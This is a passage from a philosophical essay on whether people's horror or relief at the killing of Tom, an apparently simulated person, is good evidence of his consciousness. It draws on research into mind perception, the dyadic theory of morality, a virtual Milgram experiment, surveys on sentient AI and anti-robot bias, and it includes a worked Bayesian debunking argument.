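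The stabbing also did not raise ratings of George's mind as a whole the way it had in the original study. People who attributed more pain to him also attributed more mind to him, but among people who attributed the same amount of pain, those who had read about the stabbing saw slightly less mind in him, and the two tendencies cancelled out. Wieringa and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that participants felt an automatic pull to see a victim and then reasoned their way out of it.

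It is also unclear whether people respond to cruelty or to injury. Ward's team found that accidental harm did not have the same effect as deliberate harm. But in *Seeing the mind of robots*, Kuster and Swiderska (2020) showed 253 people scenes with human or robotic figures. Visible harm made the figures seem to have more of a mind, while the other party's good or bad intentions made no difference. If that is right, onlookers would see Tom as a victim because of his wounds, and Mara's malice would add little.

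### An agent and a sufferer

Ward's findings fit a general theory of moral judgement. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people understand all wrongdoing as an agent intending harm and somebody else suffering it. They draw on a survey in which people rated the minds of beings from babies to God. The ratings varied along two dimensions, the capacity to feel and the capacity to intend and act. People tended to grant rights to beings they thought could feel, and to hold responsible those they thought could act. A puppy is high on feeling and low on acting, so people protect it but don't blame it for injustice, whereas Google is low on feeling and high on acting.

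The pattern has two roles, a wrongdoer and a sufferer, so someone who sees only one of them filled tends to fill in the other. Gray and colleagues compare wrongdoing without a second party to tennis without a partner, where a player hitting a ball against a wall can feel that something is missing. On this theory, people who see an obvious murderer will tend to see a sufferer too, whether or not there is one.

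Pluralists disagree, because they think moral judgement involves several separate concerns. They point to societies in which people care about duties to their group or their God as well as about harm and justice. Someone can condemn disrespect for a shrine without thinking of anybody in pain. Gray and colleagues reply that people who condemn such acts do see them as hurting someone, and that different wrongs can share an underlying structure, as ice and steam are both water. But their theory only requires that people *perceive* a sufferer. Unless researchers can measure that perception separately, a defender can always say that anyone who condemns an apparently harmless act must perceive a victim.

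*Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, a more recent defence, accepts that people disagree deeply about morality but traces this to different views about who is most vulnerable to harm. Two of Mara's neighbours might agree about cruelty and disagree only about whether something like Tom can be hurt.

A pluralist can explain the town's horror as a reaction to treachery against a neighbour, or to something like desecration, without supposing that people have imagined a victim. If Gray and colleagues are right, anyone who sincerely believes that the act hurt nobody should find it hard to keep calling it evil.

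### Electric shocks for a virtual woman

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, ordinary people believed they were giving a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks. In one version, 65% of 40 participants went on to the maximum of 450 volts despite his screams. The stranger was working with Milgram and received no shocks. The participants were a little like Mara in this respect, although they bore him no malice and most were visibly distressed.

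Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, repeated Milgram's procedure with 34 people who knew that there was no real victim. The participants sat in a room with images projected on its walls and floor, and gave a memory test to a life-sized virtual woman. Each time she answered wrongly, they had to turn up the voltage and press a button to shock her. Twenty-three of them saw and heard her throughout as she complained, demanded to stop, and slumped forward at the second-last shock. The other 11 saw her briefly at the start, and after that saw only her answers, as text.

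All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Of the 23 who could see and hear her, 17 gave every shock, three refused only the last one, and three stopped sooner. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. Five of those twelve knew Milgram's work well, which may have influenced them, though the difference between the groups remained when the researchers took this into account.

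Average heart rate also rose in the group that saw her, from 70 beats a minute before the test to 78 by the end. In the text group it rose at first, then fell almost to where it had started. When the woman stopped answering near the end, those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the answer wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of those who could see her read the question out again, and one called "Hello? Hello?" to her.

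Slater and colleagues suggest that participants knew explicitly that nobody was in pain, but had an "implicit knowledge" that they were making someone suffer. Since nobody was suffering, this was not knowledge but a false impression, which persisted even though the participants knew it was false. Mara's neighbours might have a similar impression after the discovery. Some participants instead described feeling bad because they wondered what it would be like if the woman were real. They were reacting to a hypothetical killing as one might react to a story, and weren't mistaken about anything.

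### Surveys about digital minds

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has surveyed Americans about artificial minds since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) covers the first three rounds, with 3,500 responses in all. In 2023, people rated their moral concern for different kinds of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains received the highest average, 3.43, and video game characters the lowest, 2.46. So the public distinguishes between the two roughly as a computationalist would, though the gap is only about one point.

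The institute's first survey, the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* of 2021, had similar results, with an average of 3.33 for brain copies. About 82% of people also wanted to protect sentient AIs from anyone who would intentionally hurt them. That question assumes that the AIs are sentient, which is in doubt for Tom. In the nationally representative part of the 2024 survey, 35% thought that sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it was not, and 40% weren't sure.

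These averages depend on who answers. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares responses to the 2024 survey from 1,099 people in that representative sample and 1,510 users of Prolific, a website where researchers recruit volunteers. Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI, averaging 2.51 against the representative sample's 2.94, and attributed less mind to it. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern.

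Wieringa and colleagues recruited through Prolific, so their participants may have doubted George's pain more than the general public would. The researchers assigned people to the two stories at random, so this difference doesn't explain the effect of the stabbing. But a rating of 2 or 3 may not match the public's opinion of robots.

None of these surveys asked about killing. Someone could feel moderate concern for brain copies and still think deleting one is murder, just as people with little affection for their neighbours think killing them is wrong.

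### The case against trusting the feeling

Ward, Olsen and Wegner say that people in their first four experiments make an "intuitive cognitive error". They assume that if there seems to be a moral harm, somebody must be there to experience it. This suggests a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining how people would come to hold it even if it were false. Its steps continue the numbering of the two earlier arguments about Mara.

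8. When people see what looks like cruelty, they tend to perceive a victim whether or not there is one.
9. So onlookers would have felt that Mara had a victim even if Tom had no mind.
10. If people would have a feeling whether or not a claim is true, the feeling is no evidence for the claim.
11. So the feeling that Mara did something terrible to Tom is no evidence that he was a victim.

The conclusion doesn't imply that Tom had no inner life. A smoke alarm that rings all day gives no information about whether there is a fire, so there may still be one.

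Step 10 needs to be more precise, because a feeling that people would have in both cases is still some evidence if they would have it more often in one of them. Suppose an onlooker starts with a 5% probability that Tom was conscious. Suppose too that she would have the feeling 95% of the time if he was conscious and 90% of the time if he was not. Then having it should raise her estimate only to about 5.3%:

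(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.053.

If she would have the feeling only 20% of the time when the victim was empty, the same calculation gives 20%. The argument depends on how readily people see a victim in something empty. The replications suggest that an attack by itself only slightly changes what people are willing to say about a robot. The virtual Milgram study suggests that a screaming, lifelike figure can produce a strong reaction even in people who know it isn't real. Tom was far more lifelike than the woman in that study.

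Another difficulty with step 9 is that it uses Ward's first four experiments and ignores the fifth. On the day of the killing, everyone took Tom for an ordinary man, so he was in Sharon's position, not George's. If the fifth experiment is a good guide, watching the attack would have made onlookers see slightly less mind in him. They already believed he had a mind because he had talked, worked and joked with them for years. The investigators may have shown that this evidence was misleading, but in that case the belief is undermined by their findings about Tom, not by the psychology of cruelty.

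The argument works better against people who already accept that Tom was a model and still feel that someone was there. They are now in the same position as George's readers. If a neighbour says, "I know what they found, but you should have heard him scream," a scream like that would affect her whether or not someone was there.

### Whether the feeling responds to malice

A defender of the feeling can say that it may be a response to malice, which Mara certainly had. If so, the debunking argument is wrong about what the feeling is about, and people merely describe the feeling badly when they say that something terrible happened to Tom.

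The ratings of Dr Richardson support this reply. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), participants gave the stabbing averages of 2.33 and 2.72 in the two experiments, while the oiling averaged just over 5 in both. They condemned the stabbing although they generally disagreed that George could feel pain, and they did not rate it significantly worse when he could show emotions. Those who read about the stabbing also thought Richardson much less kind and helpful in general. People horrified by Bert, the sadist who tortures his robot in secret, may be judging his character in the same way.

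Participants might have disapproved because they saw the robot's human creator as the victim. In the first experiment, Richardson attacks the robot, George, because he envies its creator. In the second, Richardson is the creator and has grown bored with keeping George running. Participants were only a little more lenient in the second experiment, so concern for the creator can't explain most of their disapproval. They may still have been expressing a general dislike of stabbing and smashing, as Wieringa and colleagues acknowledge. The studies also asked only whether the stabbing was wrong, not whether it was evil.

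The virtual Milgram study shows the limits of this reply. Its participants had no malice and knew there was no victim, yet many were upset by what they were doing. So some of the distress people feel at apparent cruelty must be a response to the sight and sound of suffering. Wincing at Tom's screams differs from condemning Mara, and only the condemnation is likely to be a response to her malice.

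Even condemnation may draw on imagined suffering. Gray and colleagues cite research showing that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in social emotion, judge failed attempts to harm people more leniently than others do. Gray and colleagues think this is because the patients have trouble perceiving what others feel. Since a failed attempt may cause no suffering, other people perhaps condemn it by picturing the suffering the attacker intended. That would not discredit their verdict on Mara, because she did intend a man's death, and picturing it is a reasonable way to understand what she was trying to do.

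Even if the reply succeeds, it helps only those who, unlike Calder, think that malice without harm can be enough for evil.

### Whether relief is more reliable

The opposite feeling needs the same scrutiny. When people learn that Tom was only a model, some will feel relieved and conclude that nothing very bad happened. They might have felt this relief even if he had been conscious.

Distance from a victim can make harming them seem less evil. Milgram found that people were more likely to refuse when the victim was closer to them. In the closest version, they had to force the victim's hand on to the apparatus. In the study by Slater and colleagues, the text group had the least contact with the woman, and nobody in it stopped early. She also made no protests in the text version, so her silence may have mattered more than her absence. Either way, the two groups treated her differently even though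 she was equally unreal to both. Hearing Tom described as "a process on Iris's computer" may likewise make him seem remote without giving any new information about whether he could suffer.

Relief that the victim was only a model can also be self-serving. In one experiment that Gray and colleagues describe, people who had just eaten beef jerky attributed less mind to cows than people who had eaten cashews did. In another study, executioners dehumanised inmates more than prison guards and support staff did.

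De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, looked for the same tendency in responses to imaginary robots that resemble humans perfectly in appearance and mind. In the first of their six studies, each of 204 participants saw a photograph of a human and was told that it showed either a human or an advanced robot. Those who were told it showed a robot expected to feel less comfortable interacting with it. Another study traced people's denial that the robots had humanlike qualities to the belief that robots lack biological origins. In the last study, describing the robots as workers in hazardous environments made people less willing to believe that the robots could comprehend being harmed, and reduced moral concern for them.

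A biological naturalist such as Seth could defend some of these participants. If only living things can be conscious, those participants were right to doubt that a robot's mind could match a human one, whatever the researchers asked them to imagine. But this defence doesn't extend to the hazardous work, because giving a robot a dangerous job doesn't change what it can understand.

People may also be more inclined to believe that a victim lives on as a copy when that belief suits them. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of attitudes to mind uploading, found that people who did not believe in an afterlife approved of uploading more than people who were certain there is one. Those who expect no other kind of survival have more to gain from believing that a copy would be them. But people who believe in souls may also approve less because they doubt that a computer could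 hold one.

So a person who distrusts the horror because of where it comes from should also distrust the relief. Neither feeling can replace evidence about where Tom fell between a sentence in a story and a full emulation. If the investigators found that he was a table of stored replies, that would justify the relief, however convenient. If they found only that he ran on a computer, the relief would depend on a disputed theory of consciousness, and people would have to ask whether they had accepted that theory before it suited them.

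One precaution would be to give Tom's program to examiners who did not know that anyone had attacked him, or that Iris wanted to run a thousand more like him. They would still find it hard to decide whether the program is conscious, but they would not be swayed by his screams or by a wish to excuse the attack or Iris's plan.
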